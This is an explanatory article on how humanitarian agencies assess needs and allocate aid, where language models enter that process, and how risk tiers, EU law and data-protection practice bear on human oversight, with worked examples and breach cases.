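# Human oversight of language models in humanitarian needs assessment and aid allocation

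## How needs are assessed, aid is allocated, and language models are used

Humanitarian needs assessment means finding out what people in a crisis lack, how severely, where, and how many people need help. Aid allocation covers the decisions that follow about which crises, districts, projects and households receive money, food or services, and which come first. UN agencies, governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) do much of this work jointly, on a yearly cycle. Many of their staff now use language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to summarise reports, translate and draft text. Human oversight of that use means review by people with the information, time and authority to correct, reject or stop what a model produces.

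The money available falls far short of the need. On 7 December 2026 the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) launched the Global Humanitarian Overview for 2027, its yearly summary of needs and appeals worldwide. Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026) reports that the appeal is for $37 billion to help 148 million people in 41 countries. OCHA estimates that 234 million people need emergency assistance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026), so even if fully funded, the plan would leave out about 86 million of them. In 2026 aid organisations reached 95 million people, while 31 million with severe needs received no aid.

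Press accounts of how much donors gave in 2026 disagree. Hürriyet Daily News puts the year's appeal at 45% funded, while Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026), published the same day, puts it at about 71%. The most likely reason is that they measure funding against different totals. In *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025), OCHA asked for $33 billion and marked $23 billion of it as the priority. Forty-five per cent of the full request is about $15 billion, or roughly 65% of the priority portion, which closes most but not all of the gap. A year earlier, donors had covered 28% of a $44 billion request, according to allAfrica's *Millions in Need Will Not Get Aid Unless Global Solidarity Revived* (2025), so some of the apparent recovery comes from asking for less. The UN refugee agency had raised only $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for 2026 when it announced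 a smaller request for 2027, as Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026) reports. Agencies under this pressure have an obvious motive to use language models for reading, translating and drafting.

### From field data to an estimate of need

Somalia is a useful example because aid organisations there helped to pilot the method that the UN now uses. To start gathering evidence, enumerators go from house to house with a questionnaire on food, water, shelter, health and safety. Interviewers talk at greater length with families, community leaders and clinic staff, and bring back free text, sometimes in several languages. Analysts also carry out a secondary data review, examining existing reports and datasets before collecting new data, or instead of it. ICVA's *Collective Humanitarian Planning* (2025), a position paper from a network of NGOs, adds area-based assessments and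 surveys of how communities perceive their situation, though aid cuts have reduced the supply of field data.

Country teams use the Joint and Intersectoral Analysis Framework (JIAF) to turn this material into estimates. JIAF is for analysing the data that the household surveys collect, according to *Q&A responses* from PHAP, an association of aid professionals. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), the forum in which UN agencies and NGOs coordinate, endorsed the current version. According to IASC's *JIAF 2.0 Technical Manual* (2023), partners first agree which areas and population groups to cover. Each sector, such as health, water or shelter, then makes its own estimate for every area. Finally, the sectors meet, combine their figures into one total using a fixed rule, and agree how severe conditions are overall.

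That total is the number of people in need. Under the IASC definition, a person counts if the crisis threatens or has disrupted their safety, rights, living conditions or livelihood, and they cannot restore normal life in good time without extra help. People who receive aid and still need it remain in the count.

Severity runs from 1 (minimal) to 5 (catastrophic). A formula gives each area a provisional level based on how many sectors are badly affected. For example, four sectors at level 4 or worse produce a 4. Analysts then re-examine areas with unexpected results and weigh evidence on deaths, acute malnutrition, epidemics, livelihoods and rights violations. Between one and two deaths per 10,000 people per day points to level 4, and two or more to level 5. According to the manual in 2023, no reliable model could do this analysis by algorithm and statistics alone. That judgement predates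 today's language models, so it does not establish what they can do. But the process still relies on people reaching agreement, and the JIAF toolset for the 2026 cycle includes a separate review for level 5.

Food insecurity has its own scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which sorts households and areas into five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency, and catastrophe or famine. Analysts from governments, UN agencies and NGOs agree on a phase after weighing evidence on food consumption, livelihoods, malnutrition and deaths. An IPC 3 means "crisis" and concerns food, while a JIAF 3 means "severe" and concerns several kinds of need, so readers can't interpret the number if a summary omits the name of the scale.

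Sound estimates of need in the same country can differ widely, as they do in Nigeria. An analysis under the Cadre Harmonisé, West Africa's counterpart to the IPC, projects that 33.5 million Nigerians may face crisis-level hunger or worse in mid-2027. OCHA's 2026 plan for the country counted 5.9 million people in need, mainly in the north-east, and aimed to help 2.5 million. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) gives all three numbers within a few paragraphs. They refer to different years, areas and definitions, and anyone who summarises the article, with or without a model, has to preserve those differences.

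Definitions of need also change from year to year, so a lower figure can mean that fewer people qualify, not that conditions have improved. OCHA estimated 25% fewer people in need in Burkina Faso for 2026 than for 2025, and attributed the fall mainly to tighter JIAF criteria, which now include only areas at severity 3 or higher. Concern Worldwide's *UN humanitarian overview reveals millions of people at risk* (2025) attributed stricter boundary-setting across the whole overview to funding cuts, at a time when needs were rising.

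### From the plan to the household

Country teams use the estimates to prepare a joint response plan, which they must do for any crisis that requires the support of more than one agency, according to Health Cluster's *Humanitarian Programme Cycle implementation package*. OCHA's *Somalia Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan* (2026) counts 4.8 million people in need. It targets 2.4 million of them for $852 million and prioritises 1.6 million for $350 million. Two thirds of the people in need therefore fall outside the priority group, even if every later decision is correct. Agencies afterwards count the people they reached, and that number may be lower still.

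Donors decide how to divide money between crises. IASC warns against using JIAF results to prioritise one crisis over another, because the results are meant for planning the response within each crisis. Inside a country, severity and the number of people in need guide the choice of districts. Agencies then seek money for particular projects, either directly from donors or from country-based pooled funds, which OCHA's *GHO2026 At a glance* (2025) recommends to donors as a timely channel. Reviewers compare the agencies' proposals.

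In the last step of allocation, staff choose which households receive aid. They may apply fixed criteria, consult a community committee or calculate a score from survey answers. They can make exclusion errors, by leaving out people who qualify, or inclusion errors, by giving aid to people who do not. When funds run short, pressure to avoid inclusion errors can lead to stricter criteria and so to more exclusion errors.

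### Where a language model can enter

A model can take on part of the work at nearly every one of these steps.

| Step | What staff need | What a language model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and community feedback | Answers grouped by type of need | Translate answers; assign each to a category (coding) |
| Secondary data review | A digest of existing reports | Find passages, extract figures, summarise |
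| Estimates of need and severity | Agreed figures with reasons | Gather evidence for an area, draft the reasoning, suggest a level |
| Response plan | A long document, often in two languages | Draft, shorten, translate |
| Project funding | A comparison of proposals | Summarise, score, rank |
| Household selection | A list in order of priority | Summarise case notes, suggest an order |

An error early in the process can change a district's severity rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model codes 1,000 interview answers from one district. In 40 of them, women describe fear of attack on the way to a well, and the model files all 40 under "water" and none under "physical safety". Suppose also that losing this evidence lowers the protection sector's rating from 4 to 3. If exactly four sectors had been rated 4, only three now are, and the formula lowers the district's provisional severity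 to 3. The people who meet to discuss severity see a plausible table and may never read the interviews. An error in household selection directly affects one family, who may not know that a model was involved.

### How a model produces text, and what retrieval changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The model learns these probabilities from vast amounts of text, and then from examples of good answers and ratings of answers. No step in this process checks whether a statement is true. A model trained on thousands of situation reports can therefore complete a sentence about displacement in a district with a number of plausible size and format, even if nobody has counted the displaced people. A statement or figure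 that no source supports is a fabrication, often called a hallucination, and it reads just like a correct one.

Retrieval reduces errors in a language model's answers. The software searches a chosen set of documents, gives the model the passages that match a question, and instructs it to answer from them, usually with citations. A reviewer can then check the answer against the cited passages. But the search can miss a relevant report, and the model can attach a correct figure to the wrong district or year, or add a claim that the passages do not contain.

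The source may be wrong, too. The Norwegian Refugee Council's (NRC) background notes on the 2025 appeal, as republished by allAfrica, give 28% as the share that donors had funded. In the version on NRC's own site, *2026 millions in need will not get aid unless global solidarity revived* (2025), the same line reads "2per cent". A retrieval system that drew on that page could cite it faithfully and still report 2%. Someone who checked the surrounding figures would catch the error, since $12 billion out of $44 billion is 27%.

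### Language models and older predictive systems

Discussions of AI in aid often group language models with statistical tools that agencies used long before ChatGPT. A forecasting model might estimate next season's displacement from records of rainfall and fighting. A proxy means test estimates how poor a household is from visible traits, such as the roof material or the number of children, each with a fixed weight. Such methods are also reaching the JIAF process. *Predictive Modeling for JIAF 2.0 Outcome Indicator on HR/IHL Violations* (2026), from the Global Protection Cluster, which coordinates protection work across agencies, gives guidance on using prediction for the indicator on violations of human rights and humanitarian law. For places without household or area data, the cluster's *Protection Severity & PiN Data Poor Scenario Tool for the 2027 HPC* (2026) describes a simpler way to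 derive indicative estimates from a rating of protection risks and a population baseline.

Scoring formulas and language models need different checks. A formula with fixed weights gives the same household the same score every time, and an analyst can compare its past predictions with what happened. A language model works from free text and may give a different answer on a second run. It can also give a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it produced the answer. Evidence that a poverty score works well therefore does not show that a chatbot can rank the same families reliably. Some systems combine the two, for instance by using a language model to extract facts from case notes and a formula to calculate a score from those facts. Each part of such a system needs its own test.

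### How common the use is

The best available figures on humanitarians' use of AI come from a survey that the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training body, ran in January 2026 with Data Friendly Space, a non-profit that works on humanitarian data. *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports responses from 1,729 people in more than 120 countries. Three quarters used AI tools daily or weekly, up 4.6 percentage points from the first survey in May and June 2025. Only 23.3% said their organisation had a formal AI policy, up 1.5 points, and 45% said it had none. The gap between use and policy was widest in local organisations, which had the highest daily use and where only 13% of respondents reported a policy, compared with 39% in UN agencies.

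Most of this use happens outside systems that an agency has built or vetted. Among respondents who use AI for their work, 67.8% rely on commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Of all respondents, 9% described AI as widely integrated in their organisation. The most common uses are writing and editing, research, synthesis and translation, which match the early and middle steps of the assessment chain. Fewer than 10% use AI for programming, machine learning, forecasting or satellite imagery. About 30% now use agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. The 2025 survey did not record agent use.

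The respondents chose to take part and described their own habits, and people who already use AI have more reason to answer a survey about it. Of those who replied, 47.3% worked in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.4% in Western Europe. The three-quarters figure may well therefore overstate AI use among aid workers generally. Small changes since 2025 could reflect a different mix of respondents. The 54% who believe AI has led to better decisions were giving an opinion that nobody checked against actual decisions. Daily users reported more work on needs assessment than others did, but the published results do not show how many people let a model rank districts, proposals or families.

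## Deciding which uses to allow and how closely to oversee them

Before overseeing a language model, an agency has to decide whether the task suits a model and how much checking the task deserves. SAFE AI offers one detailed method for both decisions. Three organisations published the framework in May 2026 with funding from the British government: CDAC Network, an alliance concerned with trustworthy information in crises; The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI; and Humanitarian AI Advisory, a consultancy. Agencies that follow it assign each use of AI to one of three risk tiers, which determine how much review and documentation the use needs.

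### Whether to use a model at all

*A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) asks staff to describe their problem in plain language before anyone mentions AI, and to connect it to an existing needs assessment. Staff then consider whether something simpler would work. For instance, if analysts fall behind because a dozen agencies send reports in different formats, a common template may help more than a model that summarises the reports.

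The framework also lists six conditions for refusal. If any of them applies and the agency cannot fix it, the agency should pause, redesign or stop:

- Affected people have no accessible way to question a harmful result or get it put right.
- Nobody can say who answers for the decisions that the model influences, or who can stop it.
- The system reuses old data in ways that people would not expect.
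- It significantly affects people who cannot refuse it, for example because they depend on aid.
- It replaces human judgement that the task needs.
- The main reason for using AI is urgency, cost or a donor's wishes, not evidence of better outcomes for people in crisis.

The condition about people who cannot refuse applies to almost any model that screens a household list, because nearly everyone on the list depends on aid. The agency would therefore need a real remedy, such as a route to assistance that bypasses the model. Read strictly, the condition about cost would prevent an agency short of money from using a model even to save time on meeting notes, which the same authors treat as low-risk. It makes more sense as a warning about uses that affect people outside the office.

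### What each tier requires

| Tier | Uses it covers | Typical time | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: baseline | Mainly internal; advisory output that staff can easily reverse; no direct influence on decisions about people | 1 to 2 days | Minimum organisational safeguards, the first part of an Impact Assessment, a short Transparency Card |
| 2: enhanced | Output influences prioritisation, targeting or operations, but people keep oversight | 1 to 2 weeks | Full Impact Assessment and Card, technical testing and sign-off, targeted involvement of affected communities |
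| 3: high-risk | Output directly affects access to aid, protection or information; the system faces communities or runs automatically at scale; errors are costly | Varies; continues during use | Everything in tier 2, plus ongoing monitoring, full co-design with communities and probably independent specialists |

Five factors determine the tier: how much the system influences decisions about people, whether communities use it directly, what harm its text could cause, how serious the consequences of an error or data leak would be, and how sensitive the setting is. The same technology can therefore fall into different tiers. Translating a report for a colleague is generally low-risk, whereas an error in live speech translation during medical triage could kill someone.

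When staff are unsure which tier a use belongs in, they choose the higher one. This adds days or weeks of work if the use turns out to be harmless, but if they choose too low a tier, people in the crisis would bear most of the harm. The tier doesn't depend on the agency's size, so a local NGO that screens households with a model has the same work to do as a UN agency, and may reasonably conclude that it lacks the resources to use one.

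*SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) recommends running the Impact Assessment, a structured discussion, as a workshop. A tier 1 use needs one round, before the agency commits to AI. The minimum group is someone with technical knowledge, someone with programme experience and the data protection lead. Higher tiers need a second round before anyone builds or deploys the system. At these tiers, staff who work on protection, safeguarding and community engagement take part from the start, and lawyers and policy staff join for the second round. The framework calls for outside experts at tiers 2 and 3, but the accompanying tools call for them only at tier 3. Under the framework's rule about uncertainty, a tier 2 team should invite them.

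The Transparency Card is a running record of this work, covering the system's purpose, risks and safeguards, data and test results, deployment history, community involvement and complaints, and the decisions taken. The agency publishes it before the system goes live and names the person accountable for the system. The team that builds a system should not also approve it.

The estimate of one to two weeks for tier 2 looks optimistic. Agencies have to involve communities at this level, and McElhinney and colleagues do not count a single consultation as co-design. Their fieldwork in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp depended on years of earlier work by a local partner, FilmAid Kenya. The estimate seems feasible only where such relationships already exist. Tier 1 is more manageable because agencies assign tiers to types of use. An agency can assess "tidying internal notes" once and record the result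 in its AI policy, so staff don't need to hold a workshop for every document.

### Four uses and their tiers

Using a model to clean up the rough minutes of a staff meeting is a tier 1 use, close to an example that McElhinney and colleagues give. The people who attended can spot and correct any mistakes, which affect no one outside the office in the meantime. The tier also depends on what the notes contain. Notes from an interview with a survivor of violence could endanger her if they leaked, so cleaning them up is not a tier 1 use, even if they are stored internally.

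A district needs summary is harder to classify because its tier depends on how it will be used. If a colleague wants background reading before a visit, a model's draft is tier 1 because it is advisory and easy to discard. But agencies write most needs summaries to support decisions. If the summary will inform a severity level, a targeting decision or a request for money, it is tier 2 from the outset. An analyst who does not know who will read it should also treat it as tier 2.

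Ranking districts is at least tier 2, even when a committee makes the final decision, because the order in which the committee sees the districts affects its choice. It becomes tier 3 if the committee simply approves the list, or if a district's position determines whether people there receive food. Active conflict is another reason to raise the tier, and so is a region that aid workers cannot reach to check the result.

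Screening households is tier 3 because it directly affects access to assistance. A family can lose its food because of a wrong answer, and it can't opt out of the screening. The use stays in tier 3 even though a staff member confirms every name. The definition of tier 2 mentions human oversight, but when a system fits both tiers, the higher one applies. McElhinney and colleagues say that an agency should not deploy such a system if it cannot give communities real influence over whether and how the system operates.

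### How a tier 1 draft becomes tier 2

A use can change tier even if the model, the prompt and the text stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer asks a model to summarise recent reports on district A for a colleague's visit. The draft says that 18,000 people there lack safe water, but the source says that floods affected 18,000 people, of whom 8,000 lack safe water. The error does little harm because the colleague sees the real conditions during the visit.

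Two weeks later, another officer has to divide $600,000 for water projects among three districts in proportion to the number of people without safe water. District B has 12,000 such people and district C has 10,000. The officer finds the summary on a shared drive and copies its figure for district A.

| District | Share using the draft's figure | Share using the correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| A | $270,000 | $160,000 |
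| B | $180,000 | $240,000 |
| C | $150,000 | $200,000 |

The error moves $110,000 to district A, with $60,000 coming from district B and $50,000 from district C. Nobody asked a model to allocate the money, and the officer who divided it may not know that a model wrote the summary.

Under SAFE AI, an agency must reassess the tier when staff reuse output beyond its original scope. In this case, the rule works only if the second officer knows that a model wrote the text and that nobody had checked its figures against the sources. Staff could include both facts in a label at the top of the draft, such as "Model-written summary for background reading; figures not checked; do not use for allocation." Adding the label takes seconds. Checking the figures later might take an hour for one number and its source, and much longer for a whole assessment, so it makes sense to decide early which summaries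 will feed into decisions.

### What humanitarian standards already cover

Agencies had accountability commitments long before they used language models. The Core Humanitarian Standard is a set of commitments on the quality and accountability of aid, and the Sphere Handbook gives minimum standards for humanitarian response. McElhinney and colleagues map SAFE AI onto both. They summarise the Core Humanitarian Standard as a commitment to appropriate, participatory and accountable responses, and Sphere as covering participation, inclusion and information sharing at every stage. The IASC's commitments on accountability to affected people add leadership, transparency and ways for people to give feedback.

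These duties still apply when an agency introduces a model. The agency still owes people an appropriate response when a model has drafted the assessment, and a supplier's mistake does not excuse its failure to provide one. But McElhinney and colleagues identify questions that traditional accountability frameworks may not settle. Does an agency have to tell people that automation shaped a decision about them? May it run a model on data that people gave in order to receive aid? If several agencies in one camp use different models, must they meet the same standard?

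General commitments like these also do not specify how many figures in a draft an analyst should check, or what error rate should stop a project. Complaint systems work best when people can see the harm and know who caused it. If a committee leaves a mother off a list, she can ask the committee why, but if a model ranked her family 4,012th out of 5,000 and nobody told her that a model was involved, she can complain about little except that no food arrived.

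### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main AI-specific law that might affect these decisions. It imposes duties on the "high-risk" uses listed in its Annex III. Point 5(a) of the annex covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to judge whether a person is eligible for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it.

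These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

Human oversight is among the postponed duties. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough), interpret its output, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Having a person approve each result does not exempt an agency from these duties. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains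 that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, but is required to comply with the rules. The same reasoning supports keeping household screening in SAFE AI's top tier.

According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) will not be binding even in final form and have no formal timetable for adoption. Their examples are still informative. They classify as high-risk a system that prioritises applications for income support when resources are limited, and a chatbot that gives a case handler legal answers about a particular person's claim, even though the case handler makes the decision. The Commission's *Essential Services* page treats translating an application as exempt. It also exempts summarising medical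 reports if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding, though a busy office might skip that review.

The Act applies to organisations established in the EU, to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, and to organisations elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. Point 5(a) is narrower because a public authority has to be involved. A ministry in an EU country that used a model to assess refugees' benefits would be covered. A Paris-based NGO that used one to choose which households in Somalia receive privately funded aid probably would not be, since it acts for no public authority. It is less clear whether the NGO would be covered if the European Commission funded the project. The draft counts EU institutions as public authorities, but it is debatable whether a grant makes an NGO act on the Commission's behalf. None of the Commission's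 examples under point 5(a) involves aid outside the EU.

Point 5(a) also concerns individual people, so it does not cover ranking districts. It most likely does not cover ranking NGOs' project proposals either, because the Commission excludes systems that assess companies' claims. Both kinds of ranking can affect the allocation of far more money than a decision about one household.

An EU regulator or court could not ordinarily enforce the AI Act against OCHA, the UN refugee agency or the World Food Programme, which instead answer to their own internal rules. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity, and a 1947 convention gives similar protection to specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization. A company that sells a model to these bodies has no such immunity of its own.

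### The dispute over guidance and enforceable duties

In 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published an exchange about whether agencies should go ahead with AI under these conditions. Shreenik Kundu and colleagues argued that ethical AI could help agencies cope with worsening aid shortfalls by improving how they collect and analyse data. They also warned of fabrication, bias and inaccuracy, especially in Indigenous languages and others with little training data. In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Vinck and Pham (2026) accept much of this, including that AI is useful for translation, summarising and classification. But they object that ethical guidance gives people little protection when the institutions using AI hold most of the power.

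People in a crisis often have to hand over information to get help, so their consent means little. Large agencies or suppliers usually choose the models and decide how much risk is acceptable. Vinck and Pham therefore want enforceable legal obligations covering how long agencies keep data, who may see it, how they respond to incidents and how they limit harm. They also say human reviewers need authority to intervene, an understanding of the system's limits, and records of its inputs and outputs. Where a model's output determines access to assistance, the agency should not proceed unless people can appeal and staff can reverse the result.

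Vinck and Pham argue for more than their evidence supports. They cite a cash and voucher programme in north-east Nigeria in which digital assistance deepened exclusion, an example they describe as anecdotal, though not isolated. It shows that digital systems can exclude people, but not that a law would have prevented this, because there was no similar programme under enforceable rules to compare it with. Vinck and Pham also co-founded KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform that Vinck (2026), in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, presents as a source of lessons for responsible digital commons. They therefore have some stake in the open, locally governed infrastructure they recommend.

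*From innovation to implementation* (2026), a scoping review of AI in humanitarian settings, found that most applications were prototypes, experiments or tools validated on past data. The literature mostly shows that these tools are technically feasible, with little on whether they improve decisions or outcomes in the field. So far there is not much evidence that AI reliably allows agencies to reach more people, at least when it is used for the decisions where errors do the most harm. If it did, each month spent waiting for better rules would leave some people without aid they could have received.

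The two positions conflict less when each use is considered separately. Kundu and colleagues' argument is persuasive for tier 1 work, where the possible harm is small and staff can judge the benefit for themselves, so an agency need not wait for legislation. For household screening, Vinck and Pham seem right that the safeguards should come first. Tier 2 uses are harder to decide because a model's draft or ranking influences large sums, but no individual can point to a decision to appeal.

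SAFE AI does not meet the demand for enforceable duties because it is voluntary and creates no binding obligations. It confers no certification, and agencies choose their own tier, approve their own systems and monitor themselves. SAFE AI includes plans for independent audits in a second phase, which still needs funding. It offers no test of whether agencies that use the tiers make fewer errors.

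Donors could make parts of the framework binding sooner through grant agreements. McElhinney and colleagues suggest that donors ask for a risk tier in every proposal that involves AI, an Impact Assessment at the design stage, and evidence at deployment that staff override the system when they should. They report that pooled funds currently have no conditions on AI.

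## Protecting personal data before it reaches a model

An interview can reveal someone's name, illnesses, family ties and political history. When a staff member pastes it into an online language model, a copy goes to a company's servers, often in another country, and no later check of the model's output can call it back. An agency therefore has to settle six matters for an interview file before any of it reaches a model:

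1. why staff collected it, and what the people they interviewed agreed to
2. which details the task does not need
3. whether the remaining text could still identify a person or endanger a group
4. where the model runs, and who can see the text there
5. who may open the file and the output, and when staff must delete them
6. who made these decisions, and for what reasons

Staff can settle most of this once for all the interviews in a survey. The third matter takes longest because someone has to read each transcript.

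### Purpose, consent and reuse

The Data Responsibility Working Group's *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), which the IASC endorsed, sets out the sector's common rules. Agencies must define a purpose for handling data and limit the data to what that purpose needs. People have the right to learn how an agency uses their personal data, to see and correct it, and to ask for its deletion. They may also refuse to have decisions about them made solely by an automated system, except under conditions set by the applicable legal framework.

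The binding duties come from national or regional data protection law, or from a UN body's own policies where that law does not cover it, so these principles are not a compliance standard.

The guidance takes its definition of personal data from the *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Personal data means any information about someone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Under the handbook, consent is valid only if people understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse. In an emergency they often can't, so an agency may need another legal basis, such as a person's vital interests or the public interest in its mandate. The agency must still tell people what it will do with their data. Before high-risk processing, the handbook also calls for a data protection impact assessment, which is a written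 study of the risks to people. It allows agencies to reuse data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one.

Suppose an interviewer told people their answers would "help plan aid in this district". Using a model to sort those answers by type of need fits that purpose, provided the agency has also explained that an outside company may process them. Using the same interviews to rank families for food aid is a new purpose, because someone could now lose a ration by answering honestly, and so is training a model on them.

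UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, faced a dispute over consent after it registered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. It shared their data with the Bangladeshi government, which passed it to Myanmar, the country they had fled, to help assess possible returns. Daily Sabah's *UN improperly shares data of 800,000 Rohingya refugees* (2021) reports that more than 800,000 people were affected. One of the 24 refugees interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) said that an officer did ask about sharing data with Myanmar, but "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card", the registration card required for aid.

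UNHCR denied wrongdoing, saying it had explained why it was collecting the data and had put no Rohingya at risk, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR shared Rohingya biometric data ‘without consent’*. It also said it had clear policies for keeping the data safe, Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* reports. Twenty-four interviews are too few to establish how many of the 800,000 understood what would happen. But UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them, which undermines the claim of informed consent however many people ticked "yes". Biometric Update also reports the finding that UNHCR had carried out no data impact assessment.

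The data moved through official channels, with no language model or computer break-in involved. An agency that wants to run interviews through a model faces the same problem if it asks for consent on the form that people complete to receive food. It should ask separately, say that refusing will not affect aid, and have staff process by hand the interviews of anyone who refuses.

### How a person stays identifiable without a name

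The following interview extract and the town where it is set are invented. The task is to assign the extract to categories of need, such as water, food and physical safety.

> My name is Sera Tolan. I have been the only midwife in Tarro since my colleague left. I came from the hill villages in March with my son, who lost a leg. We hill women walk to the north well together before sunrise, because the men at the checkpoint beat us when they hear our accent. We cannot go to the food distribution. It is on the other side of the checkpoint.

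If staff delete only the name, anyone in Tarro can still tell who is speaking, because the town has only one midwife. Deleting her job as well is not enough. Suppose 4,600 women live in Tarro, 240 of them came from the hill villages, and 30 of those arrived in March. If only one of the 30 has a son who lost a leg, the remaining details still identify her. If staff also remove the month and the son's injury, the speaker could be any of the 240 women.

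The text is still dangerous because the men at the checkpoint could use it to learn a time and place to find women from the hill villages. The guidance calls such material demographically identifiable information, meaning data that can identify a group by traits such as ethnicity, gender, occupation or location. It is non-personal data under the guidance's definitions but can still be sensitive, so a check that searched only for personal data would miss this passage.

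Staff could give the model this version:

> A displaced woman says that she and others collect water at an unsafe hour to avoid violence at a checkpoint. The checkpoint also prevents them from reaching food distributions.

A model can still classify the rewritten passage under water, food and physical safety. But the rewriting has removed evidence that the attackers single out people from one area, which may matter more to protection staff than anything else in the interview. The agency should therefore keep the original in a restricted folder and ask a protection specialist to assess that passage without the model.

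Someone who knows the area but did not conduct the interview can test a cleaned transcript by trying to name the speaker. The same reader should then consider what an armed group or a hostile official could do with the text. At ten minutes per transcript, 200 transcripts would take about 33 hours. Software can find names and phone numbers faster, but will probably miss descriptions such as "the only midwife in Tarro". Staff need a tool that runs on their own computer, because asking an online model to remove names gives those names to its supplier.

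The information stored with the transcript needs the same attention, because interview numbers, coordinates, file names and the interviewer's initials can all be used to trace a household. Someone who holds the registration list could also match a cleaned interview to a family by the date of arrival and the number of children, so the reader should know what other lists are in circulation.

### Breaches at aid agencies and elsewhere

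In one documented case, personal data leaked through a language model from a government programme much like aid allocation. The Resilient Homes Program offered to buy, raise or help rebuild flood-prone houses after floods in the Australian state of New South Wales. According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, a temporary staff member uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT without permission between 12 and 15 March 2025. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows and held data on 2,031 people, including names, addresses, dates of birth and health information.

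The public learned of the upload more than six months later. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* gave an early estimate of up to 3,000 people affected, which forensic analysts later reduced. The analysts found no evidence that any third party had obtained the data. The authority now blocks uploads of personal information to AI tools and limits manual downloads from its grants system. The download limits matter because they can stop a worker from exporting 12,000 rows and pasting them elsewhere.

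Published accounts of breaches at aid agencies describe intrusions into databases, and none mentions a language model. The best-documented breach is the attack on the ICRC's servers for Restoring Family Links, a service that the Red Cross and Red Crescent use to reunite separated relatives. Intruders entered on 9 November 2021 through an unpatched software flaw. On 18 January 2022, the ICRC determined that they had accessed data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and detainees (ICRC, 2022). The data were encrypted, but the intruders could read them by posing as legitimate users.

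The ICRC presumes that the intruders copied the data, though it knows of no publication or sale. It had to shut down systems for a service that reunited an average of 12 missing people with their families every day, according to an earlier ICRC statement. Computer Weekly reports that the ICRC first said the attackers had come in through an outside storage company, but later corrected this because the weak point was in its own network.

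Two large breaches followed in 2026:

- **World Food Programme (WFP), Gaza.** On 14 May, intruders reached data in the app through which people register for food and cash. The Record lists names, identification numbers, phone numbers and locations among the data, and reports a WFP estimate of about 600,000 households. Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), a joint statement by critics of the agency, says that WFP told people 17 days later. It also cites press reports that an outside expert had warned WFP of weaknesses two days before the breach. WFP suspended the app.
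- **UNHCR, at least 11 countries.** On 4 December the agency announced that someone had entered its refugee health information system through a vulnerability. The breach affected 660,000 people and exposed health information on 140,000 of them, according to Greig (2026), in *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach*. UNHCR did not say when it happened, and does not know who was responsible.

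The Norwegian Refugee Council (2023) confirmed that in July 2023 attackers got into an application used for a single programme in one country. In April 2026 it announced an investigation into a possible security issue, but did not confirm that any data had been affected (Norwegian Refugee Council, 2026).

These cases support collecting and keeping less data, since intruders cannot take what an agency does not hold. They also show that an agency's own servers can be vulnerable, that detection can take months, and that a breach can halt a service people depend on. They do not show how often staff expose data through language models, or how often model suppliers lose it. Unlike a database breach, pasting a paragraph into a private account may leave no trace on the agency's systems. These incidents include no publicly reported leak through a language model at an aid agency, but that is weak evidence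 that none has occurred, because so many aid workers use commercial tools.

### Where the model runs

| Option | Who can see the text | Cost | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A staff member's private account | The supplier, under consumer terms; the staff member, even after leaving the agency | Free or a small monthly fee | None for the agency, which also cannot check or delete anything |
| A commercial service under contract | The supplier and its subcontractors, within the contract's limits; the agency's administrators | Fees by user or by amount of text, plus legal and security review | The supplier maintains the model; the agency manages accounts and settings |
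| An open-weight model on the agency's servers | Staff with access, and anyone who breaks in | Hardware and skilled staff, even when the model is idle | The agency installs patches, watches for intruders and tests new models |

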